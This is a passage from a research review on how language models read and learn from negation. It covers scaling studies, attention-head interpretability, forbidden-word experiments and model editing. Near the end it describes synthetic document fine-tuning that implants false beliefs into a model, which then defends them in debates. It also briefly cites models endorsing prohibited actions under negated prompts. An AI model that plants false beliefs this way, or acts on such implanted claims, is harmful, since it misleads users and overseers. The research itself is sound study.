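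When 0.01% of the examples contained a negation, larger models did worse than smaller ones on the negated sentences. At 0.1%, performance fell and then rose as model size increased, and at 1% larger models did better. Training on the same text three times instead of once also helped. Performance then fell and rose with model size at 0.01%, and improved steadily with size at 0.1%.

In this experiment, more negated training text made models better at using "not", which supports Kassner and Schütze's suggestion that early models handled negation badly because they had seen too little of it. But these models had plenty of affirmative examples for contrast, and they were learning a general rule about one sentence pattern rather than a fact about a particular subject.

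### Size and language in newer models

Among more recent models, larger ones do better fairly consistently. *Towards the Roots of the Negation Problem* (Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models with 1.5 to 123 billion parameters. Each model had to decide whether a statement followed from a short text. According to one text, for example, something called "Quay" premiered at a theatre in New York City. The statement was either "Quay premiered in LA" or "Quay didn't premiere in LA".

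Only one statement in each pair follows from the text, so a model that handled negation perfectly would be equally accurate on both versions. The test requires little stored knowledge because the text provides the relevant facts. This makes it a more direct test of reading than NeQA, where a model with a lot of stored knowledge can score low because it ignores "not".

All nine models did better than guessing. On factual statements based on Wikipedia, averaged over four languages, negation reduced the smallest model's accuracy by 28% and the three largest models' accuracy by 2% to 4%. On statements about everyday scenes, it reduced accuracy by 36% for the smallest model and 8% to 15% for the three largest. Vrabcová and colleagues suggest that the scenes were harder because their short descriptions require more common sense.

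They also counted how often a model gave opposite answers to the two statements in a pair, as it should. On the English factual statements, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model did so for 74% of pairs, the 8-billion model for 89% and the 70-billion model for 95%. A model that ignored "not" would score zero.

Larger models did not always do better. On the English statements about everyday scenes, a Mistral model with 22 billion parameters gave opposite answers for only 67% of pairs, compared with 87% for a Mistral model with 12 billion. The models differ in their training data and methods, so size is not the only possible reason for the overall improvement.

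The effect of negation also varied by language, with the largest losses in Czech and smaller, unequal losses in English, German and Ukrainian. Vrabcová and colleagues begin their results by calling the differences between languages statistically insignificant, but their test of the four languages gives p = 0.0046, which is significant by their standard. They consider whether the losses were larger in Czech because a Czech sentence may mark a single negation on several words. This can't be the full explanation, because Ukrainian does the same and the models did significantly better in Ukrainian than in Czech on the everyday scenes.

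In *This is not a Disimprovement*, Barreto and Jana (2025) used a harder test of about 90,000 true or false statements, most of which contain some form of negation. Guessing would give about 50% accuracy. In the Qwen2.5 family, accuracy rose from 48% with half a billion parameters to 67% with 14 billion. In IBM's Granite family, though, the two-billion-parameter model scored 58% and the three-billion-parameter model only 50%.

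Barreto and Jana argue that, within a model family, accuracy depends more on how much attention a model pays to words like "not" than on its size. Attention is the weight a model gives to earlier words when it processes a later one. Their evidence is weak because they add up the attention in all parts of the network, so a larger network tends to score higher simply because it has more parts, and because they compare only three models in each family.

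They also found that a reminder in the prompt to watch for words like "not" could help. The reminder raised the two-billion-parameter Granite model's accuracy from 7% to 32% on one difficult type of statement, which combines negation with words that don't belong together. Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters improved from 19% to 30% on these statements, but its overall accuracy fell slightly. The reminder may therefore have made some models more likely to give a particular answer, rather than better at reading negation.

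### Results from 2026

Translation gives some of the clearest evidence that current models can tell negated sentences from affirmative ones. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) had six open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters translate 216 sentences and their opposites between English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. Every model kept affirmative sentences affirmative and negated sentences negated at least 97% of the time when translating from English, and at least 93% of the time when translating into English.

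The models did more than copy a negation marker from one language to the other. In a separate set of short sentences, 49 English translations of negated Chinese sentences had no separate word for "not", but 44 of them still expressed the negation with a word such as "unclear" or "dissatisfied". Even a model with one billion parameters can therefore carry the meaning of "not" from one sentence to another, at least when it doesn't have to decide whether the sentence is true.

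Answers to open questions are harder to interpret. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) describes a test of whether a model gives the same answer to a question and its negated version. A model would fail if it answered "Madrid" to both "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any other city would be a correct answer to the second question.

Such a failure would resemble the old error about birds, but the question is also odd. People rarely want to know what is not the capital of Spain, so a model might treat "not" as a slip and answer the question the user probably meant. Giving the same answer with and without "not" doesn't by itself show whether the model missed the word or detected it and disregarded it.

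*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that models often choose the wrong answer to a negated prompt even though adding "not" affects their preference. This makes sense if "not" has to compete with a strong existing association. In the question about Spain, many affirmative sentences support "Madrid", while "not" rules out one answer without favouring any other. Translation involves no such competing association.

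The wording of the negation still matters. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that accuracy on the same logical problem can change dramatically depending on whether the negation is a prefix or the word "not". It also cites Elkins and Chun's (2026) audit of ethical decisions, in which open models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% of the time under compound negation. A model with good average results on negation may therefore mishandle a particular prohibition.

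### From reading a negation to learning from one

These results show that models can register "not" even though it is a small part of a sentence, which refutes the simplest defence of the association argument. A model with 70 billion parameters gives opposite answers to the two statements in about 95% of pairs that differ only in a negation, and much smaller models preserve negation in translation. A model processes training sentences with the same network it uses to read prompts, so it can also use "not" when it trains on "A zorb can not swim".

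The failures don't support the argument either, because the links behind them probably come from ordinary affirmative sentences, not from denials.

Spillover can still occur in a model that always distinguishes negated sentences from affirmative ones, because the model may represent them in almost the same way. Suppose a model represents "A zorb can" as the vector (10, 1) and "A zorb can not" as (10, −1). The vectors differ in the sign of the second number, but their cosine similarity is 99/101, or 0.98, because the first number is much larger. If a training step adjusts only the weights that turn these vectors into a score for "swim", then training on "A zorb can not swim" raises that score after "A zorb can" by 98% as much as after "A zorb can not".

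## What happens inside a model when it reads "not"?

In the most closely studied models, "not" nearly always shifts the output probabilities in the right direction, but often not far enough to change the model's answer. Some parts of the network compute what the negation implies, while others still promote words that usually appear with the negated word.

All the experiments in this section test how a model reads a prompt, not what it learns from denials in its training text. They therefore bear on the association argument only indirectly, by showing which parts of the network a training step on a denial could change. Most of the models are also small by current standards, and nearly all the studies of internals used models with 12 billion parameters or fewer.

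### Negative accuracy and sensitivity

*How Language Models Process Negation* tests six open models with about seven billion parameters each. The researchers worded 162 questions in four ways to make 648 pairs of prompts. In a typical pair, one prompt is "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and the other is "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Each prompt has one correct answer, here "frog" for the first and "dog" for the second.

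Let D be the logit of "frog" minus the logit of "dog", so that D is positive when the model prefers "frog". The three measures are then:

positive accuracy = share of pairs with D(indeed) > 0

negative accuracy = share of pairs with D(not) < 0

sensitivity = share of pairs with D(not) < D(indeed)

Sensitivity depends only on whether "not" makes "dog" more likely relative to "frog", whereas negative accuracy depends on which word is more likely after "not". Suppose D is 5 after "indeed" and 1 after "not". "Frog" is then about 148 times as likely as "dog" in the first prompt and 2.7 times as likely in the second. The pair counts towards sensitivity because "not" cuts the ratio by a factor of 55, but it lowers negative accuracy because "frog" is still more likely.

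This happened often in all six models. The table gives the results in percent. Its last column shows negative accuracy after the researchers switched off part of the network.

| Model | Positive accuracy | Negative accuracy | Sensitivity | Negative accuracy without later attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
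| Gemma 2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

Sensitivity is an easy test to pass, because any shift in the right direction counts, however small. Still, a model whose preferences shifted at random would score about 50%. The researchers also repeated the comparison 500 times with random word pairs in place of the real answers, and the random pairs never produced as large an average shift. These were base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, so their response to "not" seems to come from next-token prediction.

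As with the gap-filling tests, negative accuracy may understate the models' ability, because a negated prompt has many correct answers. When the researchers averaged the logits of several correct and several incorrect answers, negative accuracy rose by four to eight points, to between 53% and 64%, but the gap between positive and negative accuracy remained large. Averaging only partly solves the problem, because it doesn't add up the probabilities of all the correct answers.

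### How a model builds "not Y"

A model could handle "an animal that is not an amphibian" in two ways. It could promote animals in general and push down amphibians, which the researchers call suppression. Or it could represent "not an amphibian" as a unit, which then promotes suitable answers such as mammals. They call this second mechanism construction, and they found both, mainly by studying Llama 3.1 and Mistral.

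Each layer of the model has many attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. In the first few layers, heads carry information about "not" to the position of the negated phrase. By layer 4, a simple classifier given the model's internal vector at "amphibian" could detect almost perfectly whether the prompt contained "not".

Heads in the middle layers then carry the result to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. In Llama 3.1, these heads are around layer 14 of 32, and blocking them sharply reduced negative accuracy. To see what the heads contribute, the researchers translated the heads' output directly into scores for words. For "not a gas", the output raised the score of "solid", and for "not located near the ocean", it raised the score of "inland".

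Another language model then checked the ten most promoted words in each of nine middle layers. It found at least one word related to "not Y" for more than 80% of the prompts. Among the words that the heads pushed down most, it found words related to Y for just over 30% of the prompts, such as "Europeans" for "not in Europe". The checker had up to 90 words to search for each prompt and would find some related words by chance, so these percentages probably overstate how often each process occurs. They still suggest that construction is the more common of the two.

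Finally, feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, turn the constructed representation into specific answers. The evidence for this step is thinner. The researchers inspected about 20 prompts by hand and found interpretable internal features for eight. One feature, active for a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, promoted "Windows" and ".exe".

Premise 4 of the association argument is that a denial mostly teaches a model to link the subject with the denied property. Construction is a problem for this premise because a model that can represent "not an amphibian" as a unit can in principle link a new animal with that unit instead of with "amphibian".

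However, the timing limits how much this helps. In "A zorb can not swim", the model has to predict "swim" before reading it. The training step that raises the probability of "swim" after "can not" therefore works on the model's state at "not", before the model can have built a representation of "not swim". That representation can only affect predictions of later words, such as those about the fence around the pond. So constructing it doesn't help the model predict a denial that ends with the denied word, but it can help when the text goes on to spell out the consequences.

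### Shortcut heads

Even if the models can build "not Y", they still prefer the wrong answer about half the time. The researchers trace many of these errors to what they call shortcut heads, which are attention heads in the middle and later layers that promote words associated with Y, whatever comes before Y. Their effect is visible in errors such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird", since "bird" often appears with "fly".

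To test this explanation, the researchers chose a layer and, from there to the end of the network, switched off attention to all but two positions: the current one and the first token, a marker that carries no meaning. The models already gave these two positions 64% to 80% of their attention at the end of a prompt, so the change is smaller than it sounds. With the best choice of starting layer, negative accuracy rose to between 64% and 69%.

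The best starting layer was always in the second half of the network. By that layer, the models had nearly reached their full accuracy on affirmative prompts, so the later heads added little to the affirmative answers and made some of the negated ones wrong. In Llama 3.1, the most harmful heads were around layer 17, just after the heads that carry "not Y" to the end of the prompt.

The gains are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers picked the best layer using the same prompts they used to measure the improvement. Even with that advantage, the intervention removed only about 20% to 40% of the errors on negated prompts, so shortcut heads explain only part of the problem.

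Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, looked for similar heads in GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of that model. They compared the probability of the same target word after affirmative and negated openings:

score = ln p(target | affirmative opening) − ln p(target | negated opening)

For sentences about capitals, the average score was 2.04, meaning the target was about 7.7 times as likely after the affirmative opening as after the negated one. According to the formula used by Al Mofael and colleagues, a positive score means that negation made the target less likely, as it should if the target is the true capital. GPT-2's scores on these sentences were all positive, so on this reading it responded to the negation in the right direction every time. Al Mofael and colleagues, however, count every positive score as a failure, which gives GPT-2 a failure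 rate of 100%.

How to interpret Al Mofael and colleagues' main result also depends on the choice of sign. A few heads in layers 4 to 6 had the most influence, and switching them off in the negated sentences raised the score. By the formula, a higher score means the target became less likely after the negation, so the heads had been making the denied word more likely. Shortcut heads have a similar effect, but they are towards the end of the network, while these are in the middle. The pattern may also be specific to the template sentences. On 360 more natural pairs, switching off the same heads lowered the average score slightly, from 0.762 to 0.755.

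### Which comes first, association or negation?

A negative accuracy of about 50% could mean that a model is guessing, or that a strong bias towards the wrong answer is cancelling out a real ability to use "not". To tell these apart, *How Language Models Process Negation* tracks OLMo 2 through training, using copies its developers saved along the way. Negative accuracy fell steeply early on, then rose again and levelled off. Guessing would have kept it near 50%, so at the low point OLMo 2 must have been systematically choosing the affirmative answer.

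OLMo 2 was already sensitive to negation early in training, so it seems to have learned associations and negation together, with associations gaining strength faster. After the low point, the effect of "not" grew strong enough relative to the associations to change more of the answers, though still far from all of them. The same fall and recovery appeared in some comparisons of model sizes.

Chan and colleagues found a similar order in OLMo 2, where the frequency of a country's name affected the model's answers before the country's size did. Both results come from the same family of models, so they don't show that every model learns in this order.

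If the order holds generally, it supports what Rende and colleagues' results suggest, that denials cause more spillover early in training than later. But the final copy of OLMo 2 still had a negative accuracy of only 54%, so later denials may still cause some spillover.

### Turning a link down without reversing it

In prompts about amphibians, the model has to give an example of something that is "not Y". *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* covers questions that are closer to a denied fact, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When models had answered the original question correctly, they gave the same answer to the negated one in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna, so the problem is not limited to small open models. Models repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident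 in it.

Most of the detailed analysis concerns Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters. The word "not" shifted the model's internal vector at the end of the prompt in a similar direction whatever the question was about. When the researchers subtracted this shift, the model returned to its original answer in up to 49% of the cases where "not" had changed it.

In later layers, the shift weakens the attention heads that normally retrieve the original answer and leads other heads to strengthen the general category, so the model still names a city. The shift then leads some feed-forward units to promote a default replacement, such as "Paris". These defaults depend little on which answer the question rules out, and the model was especially likely to repeat the original answer when that answer was also the default.

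In failures, the same changes occurred but were too weak. For example, one head that retrieves the original answer paid less attention to words like "Spain" when "not" was present. Its attention to them fell from 36% to 9% in successful cases, but only from 38% to 17% in failures. This account differs from the shortcut explanation, in which a separate set of heads overrides a correct result. Both may be right for their own prompts, because "not an amphibian" suggests other kinds of animal, while "not the capital of Spain" gives very little indication of what to answer instead.

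"Not" weakens this head but doesn't reverse its effect, which matters for the association argument. In the earlier example of the invented country Andoria and its capital Copperton, suppose that a model's logit for "Copperton" is a × w, where w is the strength of the stored link and a is the attention that a retrieval head gives to "Andoria". Let a be 0.36 after "The capital city of Andoria is" and 0.09 after "The capital city of Andoria is not".

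If the model trains on "The capital city of Andoria is not Copperton", and only w can change, the step raises w in proportion to 0.09. In the same units, the effects on the logit are:

rise after "is not" = 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.0081

rise after "is" = 0.36 × 0.09 = 0.0324

The affirmative sentence gains four times as much as the denial. Spillover is then stronger than the association argument requires, because the model learns the link through a connection that "not" has weakened and later uses it at full strength in the affirmative sentence.

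But the model also has units that respond mainly to negated prompts. Suppose one of them has an activity of 1 after "is not" and 0 after "is", and training can also change its weight. The same training step then raises the logit after "is not" by a further 1, while the affirmative sentence still gains only 0.0324. The spillover ratio falls from 4 to about 0.03. The study of Gemma doesn't show which of these routes training on a denial would use, and the example leaves out competition from the word "not".

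The weakness in reading "not" is fairly easy to reduce. The researchers trained Gemma further to amplify its response to "not", with a larger correction where it was more confident in the original answer. Gemma then changed its answer on 97% of questions of the kind used in training, up from 58%, and on 85% of other questions, up from 47%. Its accuracy on the original questions stayed about the same.

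### Don't think of a white bear

Psychologists have found that people who try not to think of a white bear may think of it more, an effect known as ironic rebound. Several studies have looked for a similar effect in language models by telling them not to mention a word. An instruction like "Do not mention swimming" forbids a word, while a denial like "A zorb can not swim" makes a claim about zorbs. In both cases, the model reads the word together with a negation marker.

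*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models with prompts such as "Write about animals on a farm. Do not mention sheep." The study added up to 1,024 tokens of other text after the prompt and measured how likely the forbidden word was to come next. In most of the models, it was more likely soon after the instruction than after the longest stretches of text. GPT-OSS-20B was the exception, with little or no such effect.

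This shows that the word became more accessible, but not that the negation was responsible. The test compares the same instruction followed by different amounts of text, so the word may be more likely just because it appeared recently, as in the mispriming test. Isolating the effect of the negation would require comparing "Do not mention sheep" with "Mention sheep", each followed by the same amount of text.

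Mann and colleagues also switched off individual heads in a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters. About 27% of the heads made the forbidden word more likely, 30% made it less likely, and the rest had little effect. Between 15 and 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. The strongest of these were in layers 12 to 17, the same part of the network as the shortcut heads in Llama 3.1.

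*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) gave models prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment", either alone or with an instruction to include a white bear or not to mention one. A simple classifier estimated from the model's internal vectors whether the concept was present. In the last layer of Llama 3.1, the average score was 0.87 for prompts that asked for the concept, 0.85 for prompts that forbade it and 0.26 for prompts that did not name it.

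This order held in most comparisons, so the study found no general ironic rebound, in which the forbidden concept would score highest. A few early layers and individual heads did show that pattern. The large gap between the forbidden and absent concepts arose largely because the classifier was detecting the words "white bear" in the prompt. At the input to the first layer, before the model had done any processing, the scores were already 0.80 for both the requested and the forbidden concept, and 0.22 for the absent one.

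Ramnauth and Scassellati found the same order when the prompt described the concept without naming it, as in "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". But a description still refers to the concept, so this result doesn't separate the effect of forbidding something from the effect of referring to it.

The effect on what the model wrote was slight. On a scale of similarity to the forbidden concept, outputs averaged 0.284 when the model was told to avoid the concept, 0.275 when the prompt left it out and 0.395 when the model was asked for it. Forbidding something unrelated, such as flowers, gave 0.299, so the small rise from 0.275 to 0.284 may have little to do with the forbidden concept. The comparison is uneven, however, because Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded outputs that named the concept after the model was told not to. This also makes their reported rate of zero such outputs uninformative.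 The results omit 33 of the 408 outputs in that condition, and if all 33 named the concept, the true rate was about 8%.

### Forbidden words and denied statements

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured more directly whether forbidding a word by name makes a model more likely to use it. Rana gave a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model 2,500 prompts, each with an obvious one-word answer, with and without an instruction not to use that word. The instruction raised the word's probability in about 16% of the prompts and lowered it or left it unchanged in the rest. Increases were more common when the model's preferred answer still contained the word (27% of those prompts) than when it did not (13%).

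The model still used the forbidden word fairly often when it was the natural answer. With the instruction, the word appeared in 44% of outputs when its probability without the instruction was at least 80%, and in 5% when that probability was below 20%.

In 62 of the 1,004 prompts in the low group, the model's preferred answer contained the word after the instruction was added. The instruction raised the word's probability by an average of 41 percentage points in those 62 prompts and lowered it by an average of about 2 points in the other 942, so the two effects roughly cancel out across the group. Rana sorted the prompts by outcome, which partly explains the large rise in the 62 failures. Still, the result shows that naming a word can occasionally lead a model to use it when it would otherwise have been unlikely to.

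The parts of the network involved differed from those in the amphibian prompts. In Rana's model, attention in the last layers made the forbidden word less likely, while the feed-forward layers made it more likely. When the model failed, the feed-forward effect was stronger and the attention effect weaker. The competition between association and negation therefore seems more general than the particular heads involved.

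Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked larger models, including Claude Opus 4.1, to copy a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". All of them represented the word less strongly when told not to think about it than when told to, but most still represented it more strongly than unrelated words. In Opus 4.1, this representation disappeared by the final layer, so it had essentially no effect on what the model wrote. In the older Claude 3 models, it persisted through the final layer.

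Lindsey also tested plain statements, which are closer to the sentences in the association argument. Before the copying task, Opus 4.1 read either "There is such thing as aquariums" or "There is no such thing as aquariums", or a similar pair about how often the writer thinks about them. The affirmative and negated versions differed much less than they did with direct instructions, or not at all. Denying something therefore left the word about as active in the model as affirming it did. But this measures only how strongly the model represents "aquariums", so a model that fully understood the denial could give the same result.

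## Do models learn what negated training sentences say?

A model can process "not" correctly in a training sentence and still learn the wrong thing from it. While the model processes "A zorb can not swim", its parameters stay fixed, and "not" affects only the vectors it computes. The parameter update that follows could make "swim" more likely only after "not", or in any sentence about what zorbs can do. Both changes can lower the loss on this sentence by the same amount, so the loss on this sentence alone does not favour the change its writer would want.

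To find out which change takes place, researchers have to train a model on negated text, or on text labelled as false, and then test it without the negation or the label. Tests with "not" in the prompt can't show this.

### Equal numbers of assertions and denials

Kassner and Schütze trained BERT on artificial text with as many negated sentences as affirmative ones. The text describes 200 invented subjects, in ten groups of 20, with 20 adjectives that form ten pairs of opposites such as "good" and "bad". Members of a group share their properties, so if a group is good, "x is good" and "x is not bad" are true of every member.

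The training text contained all the true sentences about 140 of the subjects. For the other 60, it contained only the affirmative sentences or only the negated ones, and the missing sentences served as the test. BERT could in principle have inferred these, because the sentences about the first 140 subjects show that whatever is not bad is good. But it scored about 20% on them, compared with 90% on the training sentences. If each test sentence had one correct adjective, picking an adjective at random would score 5%.

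The 90% result rules out the strongest version of the association argument, in which the model ignores "not". But most of the subjects appeared in both affirmative and negated sentences, so the training text corrected any spillover, as "A zorb can dig" did in the toy model. The 60 subjects that appeared in only one kind of sentence are closer to the case that matters, in which the training text mentions an animal only in denials.

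Suppose BERT has seen "x is not bad" but never "x is good". The association argument predicts that BERT will complete "x is" with "bad". Kassner and Schütze think BERT picks the word from the most similar training sentence, which here has the opposite meaning, so their explanation predicts the same. Choosing "bad" would account for the low score, but the score counts only right answers, so it doesn't show whether BERT chose "bad" or some unrelated adjective. BERT also scored about 20% on both missing assertions and missing denials, so denials seem to have misled it no more than assertions did.

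For the later fine-tuning, Kassner and Schütze made false sentences by adding "not" to true ones or removing it. These sentences gave BERT direct evidence that "x is bad" is false, which it previously had to infer. After this fine-tuning, BERT labelled every new sentence correctly.

### Training on one kind of sentence

True-or-false labels don't help much if the model sees them only on negated sentences. In *This is not a Dataset*, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, to label sentences such as "Bills are commonly part of birds" and "Bills are never part of birds" as true or false. They then tested it on sentences about other things.

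| Training sentences | Accuracy on affirmative sentences | Accuracy on negated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | 95.5% | about 96% |
| Affirmative only | 95.7% | about 6% |
| Negated only | 4.5% | about 96% |

Guessing would give 50%, so a score of 4.5% means Vicuna was systematically wrong. After training on denials alone, it labelled most true assertions false and most false ones true. This resembles the judgement version of the association argument, but Vicuna had not stored false facts about birds, because the test covered different facts from the training text. It had apparently learned a rule that works for denials, roughly "answer 'false' if these two things belong together", and applied it to assertions too.

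Training on both affirmative and negated sentences removed the problem, though not always for every form of negation. When the training set combined affirmative sentences with negations of a whole clause, accuracy was only 35% on negations of part of a clause. Accuracy was 95% when the negations in the training set were of part of a clause and those in the test were of a whole clause.

### Editing a model with a denial

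In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to the association argument using model editing, which changes a small set of parameters so that a model gives a chosen answer. In their example, the model correctly completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "French". They edited it to complete either this sentence or its negated version with "English", then tested it on both.

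The table shows how often a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters gave the chosen answer after being edited with MEMIT, a common editing method. The results are for a collection of facts of this type.

| Sentence used for the edit | Chosen answer after "is" | Chosen answer after "is not" |
|---|---|---|
| "… is English" | 98.2% | 69.4% |
| "… is not English" | 81.5% | 97.8% |

The lower left figure matters most. Edits that made the model produce true negated sentences, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English", usually also made it assert the opposite. Liu and colleagues tried nine editing methods on four sets of facts. After the negated edits, this Llama model completed the affirmative sentence with the denied answer 34% to 92% of the time.

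These methods are almost bound to cause spillover, because they change how the model processes the last token of the subject, here the end of "Darrieux". The model reads from left to right, so its internal vector at that token is the same whether or not "not" comes later. Later parts of the network could still use "not" to reverse the effect, but mostly they didn't. The edit also doesn't train the model to predict "not" after "is". In ordinary training, that prediction competes with the affirmative continuation, which limits spillover. Ordinary training can also change how the model responds at "not" itself, so these edits are closer to a worst case than to a typical one.

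Even these edits changed a model's sentence completions more than its true-or-false answers. Liu and colleagues edited a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with affirmative sentences and asked it whether the new statements were true. After editing with MEMIT, the model completed 93.4% of the sentences with the new answer but gave the matching true-or-false answer for the same facts only 37.3% of the time.

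*The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) used one of the same editing methods to teach models true negated statements. The models became slightly better at spotting false claims in negated text. But on one test they became worse at spotting false claims in the original text, without negation, which could be a sign of spillover.

### Penalising the denied word

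Ordinary training on a denial raises the probability of the denied word after "not". Hosseini, Reddy and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding by Understanding Not*, reversed this with a different loss, called unlikelihood. They took sentences from Wikipedia, negated them automatically and gave BERT each original followed by its negation, with one word missing:

"Humans have a rational soul. Humans do not have a rational ___."

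If the first sentence is true, "soul" makes the second one false. The loss therefore penalises BERT for giving "soul" a high probability:

loss = −ln(1 − p(soul | both sentences))

When "soul" has a probability of 60%, the loss is 0.92, and at 5% it is 0.05. A training step lowers the word's logit by η × p, where p is its current probability. The ordinary loss would raise the logit by η × (1 − p), because it trains the model to reproduce the denial, whereas this loss trains the model to avoid it.

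The original sentence is important to the method because without it, nothing indicates that "improvements" is wrong in a negated sentence like "He did not advocate navigational improvements on the Sangamon River". When Hosseini and colleagues left out the originals, BERT did poorly on affirmative probes as well as negated ones. Spillover in reverse could explain this, since lowering a word's probability after "not" may also lower it in the affirmative sentence.

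To protect BERT's other abilities, they also trained it to keep its original predictions on ordinary Wikipedia text and on sentence pairs where the second sentence repeated the first without "not". They tested the resulting model, BERTNOT, on Kassner and Schütze's negated cloze probes. On average, BERT's first choice was the denied answer 9% of the time, and BERTNOT's was 4% of the time. For example, BERT completed "iOS is not developed by ___" with "Apple" and BERTNOT with "Microsoft".

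The original BERT predicted the denied answer in 9% of the negated probes and the right answer in only 17% of the affirmative ones, so the error was about half as frequent as a correct affirmative answer. For BERTNOT, this ratio fell to less than a quarter, while accuracy on the affirmative probes stayed at 17%. Training only to preserve the original predictions reduced the error to 8%, so most of the improvement came from the unlikelihood loss.

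The benefit was less consistent on a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On examples with negation, accuracy rose from 65% to 74% when the models were trained on a small dataset for the task, but by less than two percentage points when they were trained on either of two large ones. Hosseini and colleagues suspect that the longer training made BERTNOT forget what it had learned about negation.

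### Does the model judge the denial true?

In *Probing Negation in Language Models*, Singh, Goel and colleagues examined whether BERTNOT had learned how "not" affects the truth of a statement. They compared it with two similar models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, using probes, which are small classifiers that detect a particular kind of information in a model's internal vectors.

All three models encoded the word "not". A simple probe detected with 98% accuracy whether a sentence contained it. Another probe identified contradictions such as "Germany is a member of NATO. Germany is not a member of NATO." with at least 90% accuracy.

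Singh and colleagues then trained a probe on 1,000 affirmative statements to distinguish true ones from false ones, such as "Germany is a member of OPEC". It correctly classified about 75% to 78% of new affirmative statements, but only 19% to 26% of negated ones. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the much lower score shows that the probe mostly gave the same answer with and without "not". Of the three models, BERTNOT had the lowest score on negated statements, despite its special training.

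The models did contain the information needed for the right verdict. A more complex probe, trained on 7,000 statements of each kind, was right 81% to 85% of the time. But it had to combine two separate pieces of information: whether the affirmative claim was true and whether the sentence contained "not". This is the XOR problem from the toy model, except that the probe does the last step instead of the language model.

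The result may be weaker evidence about truth than it seems, because a probe trained only on affirmative statements could score well by detecting whether "Germany" and "NATO" are associated, which adding "not" doesn't change. Still, the result fits the way Hosseini and colleagues trained BERTNOT. Training always supplied the original sentence for comparison, so the model could learn to avoid contradicting it without learning to check a denial against facts stored in its parameters.

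Newer models do much better. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that the base models of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already judged a set of negated statements perfectly. Other base models answered poorly, although probes could recover the correct judgments from their internal vectors almost without error. Further training corrected these answers, and probe accuracy stayed as high as before. As in Kassner and Schütze's experiment, training on questions and answers brought out a distinction that the model's answers had not shown before, but here the distinction was already present in the model's vectors.

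### Can ambiguous names hide what "not" means?

Singh and colleagues propose a reason why ordinary text may teach negation poorly. "The boy was born in America" and "The boy was not born in America" can both be true if they are about different boys. When a model is trained on both sentences in different documents, it has no information showing that the boys are different, and "America" is a good continuation with or without "not".

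They illustrate the idea with two possible situations, which one can think of as two boys with different tastes. The probabilities are invented:

| Sentence | "fruits" | "vegetables" | "meat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first boy likes to eat … | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| The first boy does not like to eat … | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| The second boy likes to eat … | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| The second boy does not like to eat … | 20% | 50% | 30% |

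For each boy, "not" changes the most likely next word. If the text only ever says "the boy" and half the sentences are about each of them, the best prediction is the average of the two boys' probabilities. "Fruits" then gets 40% after both "likes to eat" and "does not like to eat", and is the most likely word in both cases. If 90% of the sentences are about the first boy, "not" again changes the most likely word, from "meat" (47%) to "fruits" (56%).

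If this hypothesis is right, denials about something with a unique name, such as a named AI system, should be easier to learn from than denials about "the boy" or "the company". Singh and colleagues did not test the hypothesis, because they had no dataset that separates ambiguous subjects from unambiguous ones.

Kassner and Schütze's experiment suggests that neither ambiguity nor the rarity of negation is the whole explanation. Each of their 200 subjects had a consistent set of properties, and half of the sentences were negated, yet BERT still failed on most of the missing sentences. Negation is uncommon, though. Bhattarai and Erk (2024), in *To Learn or Not to Learn*, cite a count in which only 8.7% of Wikipedia sentences contain a negation.

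Bhattarai and Erk suspect that word co-occurrence alone may not be enough for a model to learn what "not" means, and they tried a different training task. Their model, ELECTRA-Small, learns to mark replaced words in a text. They gave it sets of nearly identical passages, with and without negation, and trained it to mark the words that made a passage wrong. After this training and the usual fine-tuning, its accuracy on one test of inference with negation rose by 19.9%. Like the extra training for BERTNOT and Vicuna, this training relied on contrasts between similar sentences.

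### Documents labelled as false

A writer can also deny a claim outside the sentence that states it, with a warning at the top of the document. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested such disclaimers in *Believe It or Not* using synthetic document fine-tuning, which developers also use to teach models about their own behaviour.

They first wrote a detailed description of a world in which a false claim is true, for example that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model then generated varied documents set in this world, such as news articles and textbook chapters, and revised them for consistency. The researchers mixed 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, on the mixture using standard next-token prediction.

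The method often worked well. Llama used the false claims in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and defended them in debates. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, examined the internal activity of a smaller model after similar training. Words like "false" and "wrong" were much less prominent there for the claim in its training documents than for other false claims.

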